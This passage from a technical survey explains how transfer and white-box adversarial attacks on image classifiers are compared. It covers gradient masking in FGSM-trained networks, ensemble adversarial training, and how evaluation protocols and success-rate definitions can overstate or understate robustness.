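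An attacker often doesn't know whether the target has a defence. Wang and Yu suggested that hiding the training method could therefore help the defender. Fenaux and colleagues treated the situation as a game in which the attacker and the defender each decide whether to use a defended model. The table shows the target's error rate on CIFAR10 under VNI-FGSM, a momentum-based attack.

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended target | Defended target |
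|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.55% | 15.68% |
| Defended | 29.82% | 29.47% |

In this example, the defender does better with a defended model whichever surrogate the attacker uses. An attacker who expects this will choose a defended surrogate too, so the defender gains nothing by hiding the defence. Across all nine attacks and both datasets, revealing whether the target had a defence helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, but never by more than 1.04 percentage points.

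## When a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack

A transfer attack can cause more errors than a white-box attack, even though a white-box attacker has everything a transfer attacker has, plus the target's weights. Tramèr and colleagues trained an MNIST network with architecture C on FGSM examples, and it misclassified only 3.7% of test digits under white-box FGSM. Its error rate rose to 29.3% on FGSM examples made on an undefended network with architecture B, a different convolutional design. Training had left much of the network's weakness in place but had made its gradient an unreliable guide for white-box FGSM.

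This is gradient masking, a term Papernot and colleagues use for defences that leave a model without useful gradients. A defender can mask gradients on purpose, for example by choosing a nearest-neighbor classifier, but FGSM training can also mask them unintentionally.

### Two ways to lower the training loss

FGSM training replaces the inner maximum of adversarial training with a single FGSM step. It looks for the network h that minimizes the average of

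L(h(x_FGSM), y),

where x_FGSM is the image that FGSM produces from h's own gradient. The weights therefore affect this loss twice. They determine how h classifies the attacked image, and they also determine which image the attack produces. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a flexible enough network can reach a low training loss in two very different states. In one, the network is robust, and no permitted image has a high loss:

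L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≈ max L(h(x′), y) ≈ 0, with the maximum over all x′ within ε of x.

In the other, which they call a degenerate minimum, images with a high loss still exist but FGSM doesn't find them:

L(h(x_FGSM), y) ≪ max L(h(x′), y).

Suppose only one pixel matters. Brightening it by 0.3 raises the loss to 5, and darkening it by 0.3 leaves the loss at 0.01. The gradient at the original value is positive, so FGSM brightens the pixel. Training is meant to lower the loss at +0.3, but it could instead bend the loss slightly around the original value, so that the gradient there becomes negative. FGSM would then darken the pixel, and the training loss would be 0.01 although the loss at +0.3 is still 5. The bend needs to be only a few hundredths wide. PGD training makes this harder because PGD starts from a random point and recomputes the gradient at every step.

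FGSM training has another flaw, which Kurakin and colleagues named label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to choose the direction of the perturbation, so the perturbation can carry a trace of the label, and the network may learn to classify from that trace. Tramèr and colleagues avoided this by computing the training examples from the network's predicted label, but their networks still masked their gradients.

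### How much of the loss FGSM misses

They measured the masking with the approximation ratio, which is the loss white-box FGSM reaches divided by the loss a strong iterative attack reaches. The table gives this ratio for their four MNIST architectures and for B*, which is B without input dropout.

| Architecture | Undefended | FGSM-trained |
|---|---|---|
| A | 17% | 0% |
| B | 25% | 8% |
| B* | 23% | 1% |
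| C | 25% | 0% |
| D | 49% | 16% |

The iterative attack may miss the maximum, so the true ratios may be lower but not higher. After FGSM training, FGSM found almost none of the available loss on A, B* and C. It did better on D, a fully connected network that Tramèr and colleagues describe as very close to linear and therefore less prone to the degenerate solution.

A low ratio could also mean that the loss had become flat near the image, leaving hardly any gradient to follow. Tramèr and colleagues ruled this out for an Inception v3 ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on examples from Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that steps toward the class with the lowest predicted probability. The ratio was 7% for this defended network and 19% for an ordinary Inception v3, but the defended network's gradients were larger, with an average norm of 0.17 compared with 0.10. Their direction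 made them less useful. The cosine between the single-step and multi-step perturbations was 0.02 for the defended network, compared with 0.13 for the ordinary one.

Examples made on the defended network were also weaker against other networks. An undefended Inception v4 had an error rate of 39.2% on Step-LL examples from the ordinary Inception v3 and 31.1% on those from the defended v3. If training had only taught the defended network to recognize attacked images, its examples should have been as harmful to other networks as those from the ordinary v3.

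### A random step before the gradient

If the bend in the loss is narrow, an attacker can step out of it before computing the gradient. R+FGSM, which Tramèr and colleagues introduced for this purpose, first moves every pixel up or down by α at random and then spends the rest of the budget on an FGSM step:

x̃ = x + αs, with each entry of s equal to +1 or −1 at random,

x′ = x̃ + (ε − α) sign(∇L(h(x̃), y)).

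As in FGSM, clipping keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. In the one-pixel example with α = 0.15, the pixel is outside the bend at both +0.15 and −0.15, so the gradient is positive again. From +0.15 the attack reaches +0.3, where the loss is 5, but from −0.15 it only returns to the original value. With hundreds of pixels, about half of the random moves go the right way.

R+FGSM would be a poor attack on a linear model. The random moves add nothing to the loss on average, and the gradient step adds only (ε − α)‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the gradient's absolute values. FGSM adds ε‖g‖₁, which is twice as much if α is half of ε. So if R+FGSM does much better than FGSM, the gradient at the original image must have been a poor guide to which changes increase the loss.

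The table gives the error rates of the five FGSM-trained MNIST networks at ε = 0.3. All the surrogates are undefended.

| Target | White-box FGSM | White-box R+FGSM | From A | From B | From B* | From C | From D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.2% | 14.8% | 6.6% | 10.7% | 8.8% | 6.5% | 8.3% |
| B | 11.6% | 11.1% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 8.5% | 4.9% | 6.1% |
| B* | 4.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% | 14.7% | 15.0% | 17.9% | 9.1% |
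| C | 3.7% | 17.1% | 9.8% | 29.3% | 21.5% | 11.9% | 21.9% |
| D | 25.5% | 47.5% | 32.1% | 30.5% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.8% |

On A, B* and C, examples from every surrogate caused more errors than white-box FGSM. The random step in R+FGSM raised C's white-box error from 3.7% to 17.1%, but examples from three of the five surrogates still caused more errors. On B*, R+FGSM caused more than nine times as many errors as FGSM and more than twice as many as examples from the best surrogate.

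FGSM training did roughly halve C's error rate on examples from B, which was 55.8% without the defence. The improvement looks far greater under white-box FGSM, where C's error rate fell from 81.8% to 3.7%.

The choice of surrogate affects how easy the masking is to detect. For target C, the error rate under transfer ranged from 9.8% with surrogate A to 29.3% with surrogate B. For target D, an evaluator who used only an undefended copy of D as the surrogate would have measured 21.8%. That is below the white-box rate of 25.5%, so the evaluator would have had no reason to suspect masking. Any of the other four surrogates would have revealed it.

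On ImageNet, the defended Inception v3 misclassified 26.6% of images under white-box Step-LL and 64.8% when the attack began with a random step. An attack that took two gradient steps from the original image reached 58.3%, so replacing the first gradient with random signs made the attack stronger. The random step doesn't help a transfer attack, though. Examples from an undefended Inception v4 fooled the same target on 36.3% of images without the random step and 31.4% with it. An undefended surrogate probably has little gradient masking to escape, so the random step wastes part of the perturbation budget.

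Training on R+FGSM examples didn't solve the problem either. When Tramèr and colleagues trained architecture A this way, it correctly classified more than 90% of R+FGSM examples but only 18.0% of 20-step PGD examples. In a note added to the paper in 2020, they report that Wong and colleagues later got much better results from R+FGSM training by tuning the step size and stopping early. Those networks were about as robust to white-box attacks as networks trained on multi-step attacks, so single-step training doesn't have to cause masking.

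### Why architecture B was different

Architecture B is the only one in the table for which the white-box attack did more damage than transfer. Its error rate was 11.6% under white-box FGSM, 11.1% with the random step and at most 8.9% under transfer. B* is the same architecture without input dropout (the random blanking of pixels during training), and FGSM training masked B*'s gradients badly.

Tramèr and colleagues think the random mask makes the training examples more varied. The network can't rely on a bend in the loss surface at one exact image if it never sees that image twice in the same form. Dropout in later layers had no such effect. Input dropout also slowed training considerably, and adding it to models A, C and D helped only marginally.

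B's good results don't show that it was robust. White-box FGSM reached only 8% of the iterative attack's loss, down from 25% before the defence. A ratio of losses doesn't translate directly into an error rate, but FGSM, R+FGSM and the transferred examples could all have missed a lot of loss.

### Earlier signs

Goodfellow and colleagues had published a mild case of the same reversal in 2014. They trained a maxout network on FGSM examples at ε = 0.25, which lowered its error rate under white-box FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%. Examples made on an undefended maxout network gave it an error rate of 19.6%. The difference is only 1.7 points, or about 170 digits, but the white-box attack should have caused many more errors than the transfer attack. Examples made on the defended network gave the undefended one an error rate of 40.9%, less than half its 89.4% under white-box FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues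 took these results as a sign that the defended network was more robust. The results are also consistent with training having made the network's gradient less useful for finding adversarial examples, whether against itself or against other networks.

In 2016, Papernot and colleagues found a much larger gap. They trained MNIST networks on FGSM examples with two perturbation sizes, then attacked them with FGSM, using gradients from either the target or a surrogate trained on the target's outputs.

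| Budget in training | Budget in attack | White-box success | Transfer success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

They concluded that training against small changes masks gradients, while training against large ones prevents the transfer attack. The second claim hasn't held up. Tramèr and colleagues also trained at ε = 0.3, and four of their five networks had error rates above 10% against their strongest surrogates. Mądry and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained on FGSM examples at 0.3 had no robustness to PGD. The 1.31% probably reflects a surrogate that was too weak for this target.

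Papernot and colleagues also tested defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's class probabilities, smoothed by a setting called the temperature. White-box FGSM failed against the distilled MNIST network, but FGSM examples from a surrogate succeeded at all three temperatures tested. They suggest that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training images. The surrogate did not have this defence, so its gradients were still usable.

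### Ensemble adversarial training

Masking is possible because the adversarial examples used in training are generated from the network being trained, so it can learn to make them weaker. Tramèr and colleagues proposed ensemble adversarial training as a remedy, which generates some of the examples from other, fixed networks.

1. Train one or more ordinary networks and fix their weights.
2. For each batch of training images, choose a source, either the network in training or one of the fixed networks.
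3. Make adversarial examples on that source.
4. Update the network in training on both the clean and the adversarial images.

The model being trained can't weaken the examples from the fixed networks by distorting its own loss surface. Training on these examples also takes less computation than PGD training, since a fixed network's gradients can be computed once and reused.

For each MNIST architecture, they trained one version with a single fixed network of the same architecture and another with three fixed networks of different architectures. They tested both versions with FGSM, I-FGSM, and PGD with the margin loss, each run on newly trained copies of A, B, C and D, for twelve transfer attacks in total. The paper's text gives the budget as ε = 0.3, but its table caption gives 16. The caption appears to be a mistake, since the ImageNet experiments used 16 on a 256-level scale. The table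 below gives error rates.

| Target | Fixed networks | White-box FGSM | Worst transfer attack | Average transfer attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | none | 2.2% | 10.8% | 7.7% |
| A | one | 7.0% | 6.6% | 5.2% |
| A | three | 5.4% | 6.5% | 4.3% |
| B | none | 11.6% | 8.9% | 5.5% |
| B | one | 10.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| B | three | 14.0% | 8.8% | 5.1% |
| C | none | 3.7% | 29.3% | 18.7% |
| C | one | 1.9% | 17.2% | 10.7% |
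| C | three | 3.6% | 14.5% | 8.4% |
| D | none | 25.5% | 32.5% | 23.5% |
| D | one | 21.5% | 38.6% | 28.0% |
| D | three | 29.4% | 29.8% | 15.6% |

The method worked well for A and C, and three fixed networks halved C's worst-case error. It changed little for B, where no transfer attack had beaten white-box FGSM. For D, a single fixed network raised the worst-case error from 32.5% to 38.6% and the average from 23.5% to 28.0%. Tramèr and colleagues don't explain this. D's gradients were the least masked, so the method had less to repair, but that would explain a lack of improvement, not a six-point rise in worst-case error. The cause may be an unlucky training run, since there was only one network of each kind. With three fixed networks, D's average error fell to 15.6%.

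The white-box column shows that some masking remained. With one fixed network, C had an error rate of 1.9% under white-box FGSM and 17.2% under the worst transfer attack, a gap of about 15 points, down from 26. For A, one fixed network closed the gap. The repair was also partial for the ImageNet networks. The approximation ratio for Inception v3 was 7% after ordinary single-step training and 13% or 18% after ensemble training, depending on which fixed networks were used.

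### What later attacks did to the ImageNet results

Ensemble training did not make the ImageNet networks robust to multi-step white-box attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that this mattered little against an attacker without the weights, because multi-step attacks transferred poorly. Their strongest network, an Inception ResNet v2, misclassified 20.2% of clean images and only 27.0% of images under the worst of their transfer attacks. It came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on defences.

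They supported this with a theorem. If a network trains on examples from a set of fixed attacks, then with probability at least 1 − δ the gap between its average training loss and its expected loss on a future attack is at most

disc + 2R_N + O(√(ln(1/δ)/N)).

N is the number of training examples and R_N measures how flexible the network family is. The last two terms shrink as N grows, but disc doesn't. It measures how much two models' rate of agreement can differ between the training attacks' examples and the future attack's. The guarantee is therefore useful only if future attacks resemble the training attacks, or at least aren't much stronger.

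Researchers later made transfer attacks much stronger by adding momentum, using transformed copies of the image, and routing gradients through a residual network's skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged. In the 2020 note, Tramèr and colleagues report that the best of these attacks, by Wu and colleagues, reduced their most robust ImageNet model to 22% accuracy at ε = 16/255. Tramèr and colleagues changed the abstract's claim of "strong" robustness to "stronger" and now regard training on multi-step attacks as the better defence against both white-box and black-box attackers. Ensemble training still helped against the new attacks, but it gave much less protection than the original test had indicated.

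### The diagnostic rule

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner turned the reversal into a general test in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a machine learning conference, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients, their term for masking caused by a defence's design. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Some used operations with no useful derivative, some added randomness at test time, and some ran such long computations that the gradient vanished or exploded.

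The logic of the test is simple. Let A_w be the target's accuracy under the white-box attack and A_t its accuracy under the transfer attack. Both are upper bounds on its robust accuracy R, so

R ≤ min(A_w, A_t).

If the target's accuracy under the transfer attack (A_t) is lower than its accuracy under the white-box attack (A_w), the white-box attack has missed some adversarial examples, and A_w overstates the target's robustness. If A_w is lower, the comparison does not show how far A_w is above the target's true robust accuracy (R).

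For example, thermometer encoding, one of the nine defences, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the code unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. The defence's designers combined it with adversarial training on CIFAR10 and reported 80% accuracy under a white-box attack they had built for it, at ε = 0.031. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, which revealed the gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues then used the real encoding to compute the network's output but a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, below what adversarial training achieved without the encoding.

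The transfer attack thus showed that the original evaluation was wrong, but it revealed only 13 of the 50 points of error. Defense-GAN's results on MNIST had also suggested a flawed evaluation, because accuracy was higher under white-box FGSM than under transfer. Athalye and colleagues attacked Defense-GAN using the same substitution and succeeded on 45% of digits, with a limit on the total size of the change rather than on the change to each pixel.

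When a transfer attack does more damage than a white-box attack, the white-box attack was too weak. Gradient masking can cause this, but so can using a single-step attack or stopping too soon. Against Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained MNIST network, FGSM examples from architecture B did slightly more damage than white-box FGSM, but white-box PGD did far more damage than any transferred examples. Athalye and colleagues found no sign of obfuscated gradients in PGD training. Evaluators should therefore compare transfer attacks with the strongest white-box attack available.

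They list four other warning signs in white-box tests.

- A single-step attack causes more errors than an iterative one.
- An attack with no limit on the change fails on some images.
- Random sampling within the budget finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.
- A larger budget doesn't cause more errors.

Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing white-box and transfer attacks image by image. Suppose a white-box attack fools a target on 1,000 of 10,000 digits and a transfer attack fools it on 700. The white-box attack is stronger on average, as expected. But if it failed on 300 of those 700 digits, then it missed at least 300 errors, and robust accuracy is at most 87% instead of 90%. Masking can vary between images in this way. Tramèr and colleagues found no adversarial direction close to the gradient of the defended Inception v3 for about 80% of the photographs they tested,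 but for most of the rest they found at least 90 such directions, all perpendicular to one another.

### When the alarm stays silent

A target can pass a transfer-attack test because the surrogate is bad. Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR10 results for two FGSM-trained targets show how this happens. Each surrogate in the table has the same architecture as its target, and ε is 8/255.

| Attack | Small target's accuracy | Wide target's accuracy |
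|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| White-box FGSM | 90.9% | 95.1% |
| White-box FGSM after a random step | 90.4% | 95.0% |
| FGSM from a naturally trained surrogate | 64.2% | 53.7% |
| FGSM from an FGSM-trained surrogate | 90.7% | 92.2% |
| White-box PGD, seven steps | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Both targets were more accurate on white-box FGSM examples than on clean photographs, which suggests label leaking. The random step that worked so well on MNIST revealed no weakness here, and neither did FGSM examples from a surrogate with the same defence, on which accuracy stayed above the clean level. Only white-box PGD and examples from the naturally trained surrogate revealed a problem, and the targets still classified more than half of that surrogate's examples correctly when their true robust accuracy was zero. Matching the target's defence is good advice when the defence is PGD training, but if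 the defence masks gradients, a matching surrogate can have the same fault.

Carlini and colleagues include the comparison with transfer attacks in a long checklist whose items they call "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation. They expect some completely ineffective defences to pass every check. The rule can therefore safely be used only to reject a white-box result, not to confirm it.

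Researchers still sometimes use this comparison in reverse, as evidence against obfuscated gradients. *Fluently Lying* (2026) attacks EMS-YOLO, an object detector built on a spiking neural network, whose units communicate in brief pulses. White-box attacks had extreme effects and transferred examples had almost none, which the paper counts as evidence that gradients were not obfuscated. This is weak evidence, because any white-box attack that works at all will beat a transfer attack that does nothing. The paper's better evidence is the steady trend it found as the attack became stronger, from 10-step PGD to 100-step APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It leaves the full AutoAttack suite to future work.

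### Masking in undefended networks

Gradients can also fail in a network with no defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) attacks classifiers that decide whether a voter has marked a bubble on a ballot. After ordinary training, two of the architectures, a simple convolutional network and a ResNet-20, often gave probabilities of exactly 1 and 0. The paper traces this to the limited numerical precision of the software and graphics processors.

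The gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each class score is the predicted probability minus the correct one. If the network assigns a probability of exactly 1 to the correct class and 0 to every other class, these differences are all zero, and so is the gradient at every pixel. FGSM then returns the original image, and PGD never moves from its starting point if the probabilities there are also exactly 1 and 0. The network looks robust on that image, although neither attack has searched for a perturbation that changes the prediction.

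A third architecture, VGG-16, showed another of the warning signs, because APGD did not always cause more errors when the budget grew. In the paper, switching the attack to a modified version of the DLR loss fixed the problem. This loss compares the class scores directly, so it still has a gradient when the probabilities have rounded to 1 and 0.

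## How a transfer score can overstate or understate robustness

Every error that a valid transfer attack causes is a real weakness of the target, but the attack may miss other weaknesses. A transfer score can therefore overstate worst-case robustness but not understate it. The score can still underestimate how well the target would do against a less capable attacker, and a faulty protocol can count errors that the attack didn't cause.

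### Why a valid attack gives an upper bound

For test image i with label yᵢ, let Bᵢ be the set of permitted images, and let cᵢ(x′) equal 1 if the target classifies x′ as yᵢ, and 0 otherwise. Robust accuracy, R, is the average over test images of the lowest value of cᵢ in Bᵢ. Accuracy under attack, A, is the average of cᵢ(x′ᵢ), where x′ᵢ is the one image the attack produced for test image i.

The attack's image x′ᵢ is in Bᵢ, so the minimum of cᵢ over Bᵢ is at most cᵢ(x′ᵢ) for every test image. Averaging over the images gives R ≤ A.

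The proof requires only that every attacked image is within the budget and that both averages cover the same digits, so the inequality holds for any surrogate. It also holds for random noise or no change at all, so even clean accuracy is an upper bound on R. The gap A − R is the share of digits for which some permitted change would fool the target but the attack didn't find one. Testing more digits gives a more precise estimate of A but doesn't close this gap.

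Accuracy under a transfer attack is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, so it can't rank two targets. A target that scores 96% may still have lower robust accuracy than one that scores 93%. Uesato and colleagues warn about this for defences that transform an image before classifying it. Evaluators often attack the classifier without the transformation, then test the full system on the resulting images. The full system looks robust as long as its weaknesses differ from the bare classifier's. PixelDefend, a defence that repairs images before classification, had 75% accuracy on CIFAR10 in its original evaluation but less than 10% under stronger attacks.

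The inequality also lets an evaluator try any number of attacks and keep the most damaging one, since the score still can't fall below R for those digits. Picking the best of many classifiers on one test set, by contrast, favors classifiers that did well by chance.

### When a score is too low

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how well the target would withstand an attacker who has the public training digits but doesn't know the architecture. The right measure is the target's average accuracy under attack across the surrogates this attacker could train, which may be well above R. If the evaluator uses a better surrogate than the attacker could obtain, the result will be a valid bound on R but will understate robustness against this attacker.

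*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests transfer attacks on purifiers, which clean an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The surrogate and the target had different purifiers but the same ResNet-50 classifier, so the attacker had full access to the target's classifier. When the surrogate's purifier was based on a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, a version of PGD succeeded 80.4% of the time on average at ε = 4/255.

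The researchers shared the classifier to isolate the effect of the purifier. Even with a shared classifier, the success rate against DiffPure, one of the target purifiers, was only 7.4% with a simple averaging filter, compared with 63.6% with the diffusion surrogate. But an attacker who had to train a separate classifier would probably do worse than 80.4%.

Choosing surrogates after seeing the target's answers has a similar effect. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) uses the target's answers to adjust the weights of about 20 surrogates. The attack needed only three queries on average to make a target choose a particular wrong class, but it is still a query attack. An evaluator who tries 20 surrogates on the target and reports the most damaging one has also used the target's answers. An attacker without that access couldn't have known which surrogate to pick.

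The inequality no longer holds if attacked images exceed the budget. Wang and colleagues recommend saving attacked images in an ordinary format such as PNG or JPG before testing them, because real attacks often use saved files. An MNIST file has 256 brightness levels, and ε = 0.3 equals 76.5 steps between them. Rounding can turn a change of 76.5 steps into 77, or 0.302, which is over the limit. Capping every change at 76 steps avoids this. PNG then preserves the pixels exactly, but JPG compression can alter them again and exceed the budget.

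A mistake in the pixel scale matters much more. If the code stores pixels from −1 to 1, the usual budget of 0.3 becomes 0.6 on that scale. Leaving it at 0.3 halves the permitted change and overstates the target's robustness. Converting it twice gives 1.2, which is enough to turn every digit into a gray square.

A perturbation can also change what the image shows. *SoK* distinguishes three meanings of an untargeted error. The target's answer can differ from the original label, from the target's own answer on the clean image, or from the correct label of the changed image. The attacks in the survey use the first meaning and assume that the correct label hasn't changed. If people found that 40 of a target's 400 errors were on digits that had become unreadable or looked like another digit, excluding those errors would raise accuracy from 96.0% to 96.4%. The 96.0% would still be a valid bound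 on R, because R uses the original labels, but it would understate how well the target classifies digits.

### Three surrogates and three summaries

Suppose a target misclassifies 120 of 10,000 clean digits and still gets all 120 wrong under attack. The evaluator attacks it from three surrogates, and the target misclassifies 400 digits each time. Each attack therefore causes 280 new errors. Accuracy is 96.0% in all three tests, so the average and the lowest score are both 96.0%.

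A third summary counts a digit as lost if the target misclassifies any of its three attacked versions. The result depends on how much the three sets of new errors overlap.

| Overlap between the three sets of 280 new errors | Total errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The same 280 digits each time | 400 | 96.0% |
| 140 digits in all three sets, and 140 found by each surrogate alone | 680 | 93.2% |
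| Overlap only by chance | about 936 | 90.6% |
| No overlap | 960 | 90.4% |

The maximum is 120 + 3 × 280 = 960 errors. The first and last rows have the same average score and the same lowest score, so a paper that reports 96.0% three times may contain evidence that robust accuracy is at most 90.4%. Real surrogates would probably fall between the first and third rows, because some digits are easy to attack from any network.

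For K surrogates, let x′ᵢₖ be the version of digit i made on surrogate k. The summaries always come in the same order:

R ≤ (1/m) Σᵢ minₖ cᵢ(x′ᵢₖ) ≤ minₖ A(h, h′ₖ) ≤ (1/K) Σₖ A(h, h′ₖ).

The second term is the per-image worst case, the third is the lowest single score, and the last is the average. Carlini and colleagues recommend combining attacks by taking the per-image worst case, because it is the tightest of the three bounds.

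Each summary also assumes a different attacker. The average applies to an attacker who picks one surrogate at random and gets one attempt per digit. The lowest single score applies to one who already knows which surrogate works best. The per-image worst case applies to one who gets K attempts at each digit.

### How far apart the summaries can be

In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured the difference on networks that judge whether a picture of a face is real or manipulated. They trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They used each detector to make adversarial versions of 2,000 manipulated images at ε = 8/255, then tested those images on the other 59 detectors.

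The attacks were a version of AutoAttack and CW-EOT, a margin-loss attack that averages gradients over small random rotations, shifts and other changes. The table gives success rates, averaged over the 60 targets, on images that each target classified correctly before the attack. The restricted set leaves out any surrogate that shares the target's architecture or was trained on all of the target's manipulated images.

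| Summary | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over surrogates | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Per-image worst case, restricted surrogates | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Per-image worst case, all 59 surrogates | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

The average for AutoAttack suggests that the detectors are hard to fool with black-box attacks, but on over 90% of images, at least one surrogate's version fooled the target. Mamede and colleagues describe the worst-case figures as upper bounds on an attacker's success, not as the success an attacker should expect without feedback.

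The high rates could occur even if no single surrogate was good. If each of 59 attacks succeeded on a random 7.21% of images, at least one would succeed on 98.8% of them. The restricted sets contained only 30 or 40 surrogates, so some of the drop from 96.37% to 64.48% may come from having fewer attempts. Random noise with the same number of attempts per image would be a useful control, especially because the detectors were not very accurate on the full mix of manipulations and many images may have been close to the decision threshold.

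The number of surrogates affects even the lowest single score. If scores from different surrogate seeds follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the lowest of three will be about 0.4 points below the average and the lowest of ten about 0.8 points below it. A defence tested against ten surrogates would look slightly worse than an equally good one tested against three. Comparisons between defences should therefore use the same number of surrogates and attacks.

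### What counts as a success

Papers also differ in which images they include in the calculation. Suppose that, for one surrogate in the worked example, half of the 10,000 attacked digits fool the surrogate itself. The target misclassifies 350 of those 5,000 and 50 of the other 5,000. Suppose also that 200 clean digits are each misclassified by at least one model in the study. These include the target's 120 clean errors, and 50 of the target's 280 new errors are on the remaining 80. Finally, suppose that on 30 of the 120 digits that the target gets wrong with or without the attack, the attack changes its answer from one wrong digit to another.

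| What the evaluator counts | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on all attacked digits | 400 / 10,000 | 4.00% |
| New errors on digits the target got right when clean | 280 / 9,880 | 2.83% |
| Changed answers on all digits | 310 / 10,000 | 3.10% |
| Errors on attacked digits that fooled the surrogate | 350 / 5,000 | 7.00% |
| Errors on digits every model got right when clean | 230 / 9,800 | 2.35% |

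Any of these could appear in a paper as the attack success rate, and the highest is three times the lowest. Wang and colleagues use the first definition, and Mamede and colleagues use the second. *BlackboxBench* (2023), a benchmark of black-box attacks, counts an attack as transferring if it changes the model's answer, which would include a change from a wrong answer to the right one. Kurakin and colleagues reported the fourth rate in their ImageNet experiments, and *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* uses the fifth.

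The first definition matches robust accuracy as defined above. An unmodified image is within the budget, so a digit that the target misclassifies when clean can't count as robust. The only misleading part is calling those errors successes of the attack. The second definition excludes those errors, and a reader can convert between the two if the paper gives clean accuracy. In the example, 98.8% × (1 − 0.0283) = 96.0%.

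The other filters are harder to correct for. The 7.00% can't be converted without knowing how the target did on the 5,000 digits that failed to fool the surrogate. The last filter makes comparisons between models fairer because every model is tested on the same digits, but it removes difficult ones and depends on which models are in the study. Adding one poor classifier could raise every other model's apparent robustness. Without the target's results on the 80 other excluded digits, a reader could conclude from the 2.35% only that the target's accuracy on all 10,000 was between 95.7% and 96.5%.

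Errors on clean images matter far more for defended ImageNet models than for MNIST models. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, the 27 gradient-based attacks produced error rates between 36.5% and 95.3% on an undefended VGG-16, but only between 39.7% and 49.7% on the adversarially trained model. Since such different attacks all produced error rates of at least 39.7% on the defended model, errors on clean images probably make up much of that figure.

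A study can also depart from its own stated definition. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* says that every system classified its test images correctly before the attack, but it reports clean accuracies of 87.0% to 97.8% with the purifiers in place. The purifiers' own errors may therefore account for up to 6.5 points of the 80.4% average success rate.

The same paper adjusts for how easy each target is to fool by dividing the transfer success rate by the white-box success rate. This ratio helps compare targets, but it is only as reliable as the white-box attack. For Tramèr and colleagues' FGSM-trained network C, whose gradients were masked, the ratio would be a meaningless 792%.

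### Protocols that flatter a defence or an attack

A defence looks more robust than it is when the attack stops too soon. Studies usually run untargeted transfer attacks for about ten steps, and *SoK* found that such fixed limits can hide most of an attack's strength. In a targeted test on DenseNet-201, one momentum-based attack succeeded less than 20% of the time at the usual 40 steps but nearly 80% of the time with a longer run. It looked slightly weaker than a rival attack after the same number of steps, but did better with the same computing time because each of its steps took about half as long.

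Stopping an attack as soon as it fools the surrogates lowers the transfer score, because success on the surrogates reached 100% almost immediately, while success on the target was still low and rising. Running longer doesn't always help. Against an adversarially trained Inception v3, success peaked at about ten steps, even though the loss on the surrogates kept climbing. An attacker without feedback from the target has no reliable way to find that peak. An evaluator who reports the best step count for each target has chosen it using the target's outputs, which such an attacker wouldn't have.

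Comparing a new attack with weak ones makes it look stronger than it is. Wang and colleagues found that several newer gradient-based attacks did worse than VMI-FGSM, an older method that stabilizes each gradient using gradients at nearby points. Averaged over the 12 targets other than the surrogate, VMI-FGSM succeeded 48.8% of the time, compared with 31.0% for AI-FGTM and 34.9% for AdaMSI-FGM.

*SoK* gives an example of an unfair comparison between query attacks. ODS-RGF, which uses four surrogates to guide its search, had needed fewer queries than Square Attack, a random search that uses none. *SoK* gave Square Attack the same surrogates in the simplest way, by trying transferred images first and searching only when those failed. Square Attack then needed 117 queries on average, down from 2,317 without surrogates, while ODS-RGF needed 1,242.

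Easy targets can hide differences between attacks or reverse their ranking. *SoK* found that almost every attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against undefended networks when the budget was large enough. Against an adversarially trained network, the best and worst attacks' success rates differed by about 30 percentage points. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that uses shifted copies of the image (TIM) did worse than one that uses resized copies (DIM) against all seven undefended targets. But TIM did better against three of the five defences, including DiffPure, where it succeeded 32.3% of the time and DIM 19.9%.

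Large perturbation budgets can also exaggerate how much two networks have in common. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* made adversarial examples on an undefended ResNet-50 with seven attacks and tested them on three other undefended networks. At ε = 16/255, the attacks' average success rates ranged from 6.2% for PGD to 71.9% for OPS. At 4/255, they ranged from 2.8% to 14.3%. When the attacks had to produce a particular wrong class at 16/255, the highest success rate was 11.7%.

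The drop only partly supports the paper's warning about image damage, because a smaller budget weakens every attack, including one that exploits a weakness the models really share. Changing the surrogate had an even larger effect than changing the attack. PGD examples made on a defended Swin-B, an image transformer, succeeded 78.3% of the time on the same three targets at 16/255.

An average transfer score can mislead if it includes the surrogate itself. Wang and colleagues include it in the averages they publish for their gradient-based attacks, and I-FGSM succeeded on it 99.6% of the time, compared with 49.2% for FGSM. FGSM's published average is therefore only 2.6 points higher than I-FGSM's, whereas its lead over the 12 actual transfer targets is 7.0 points.

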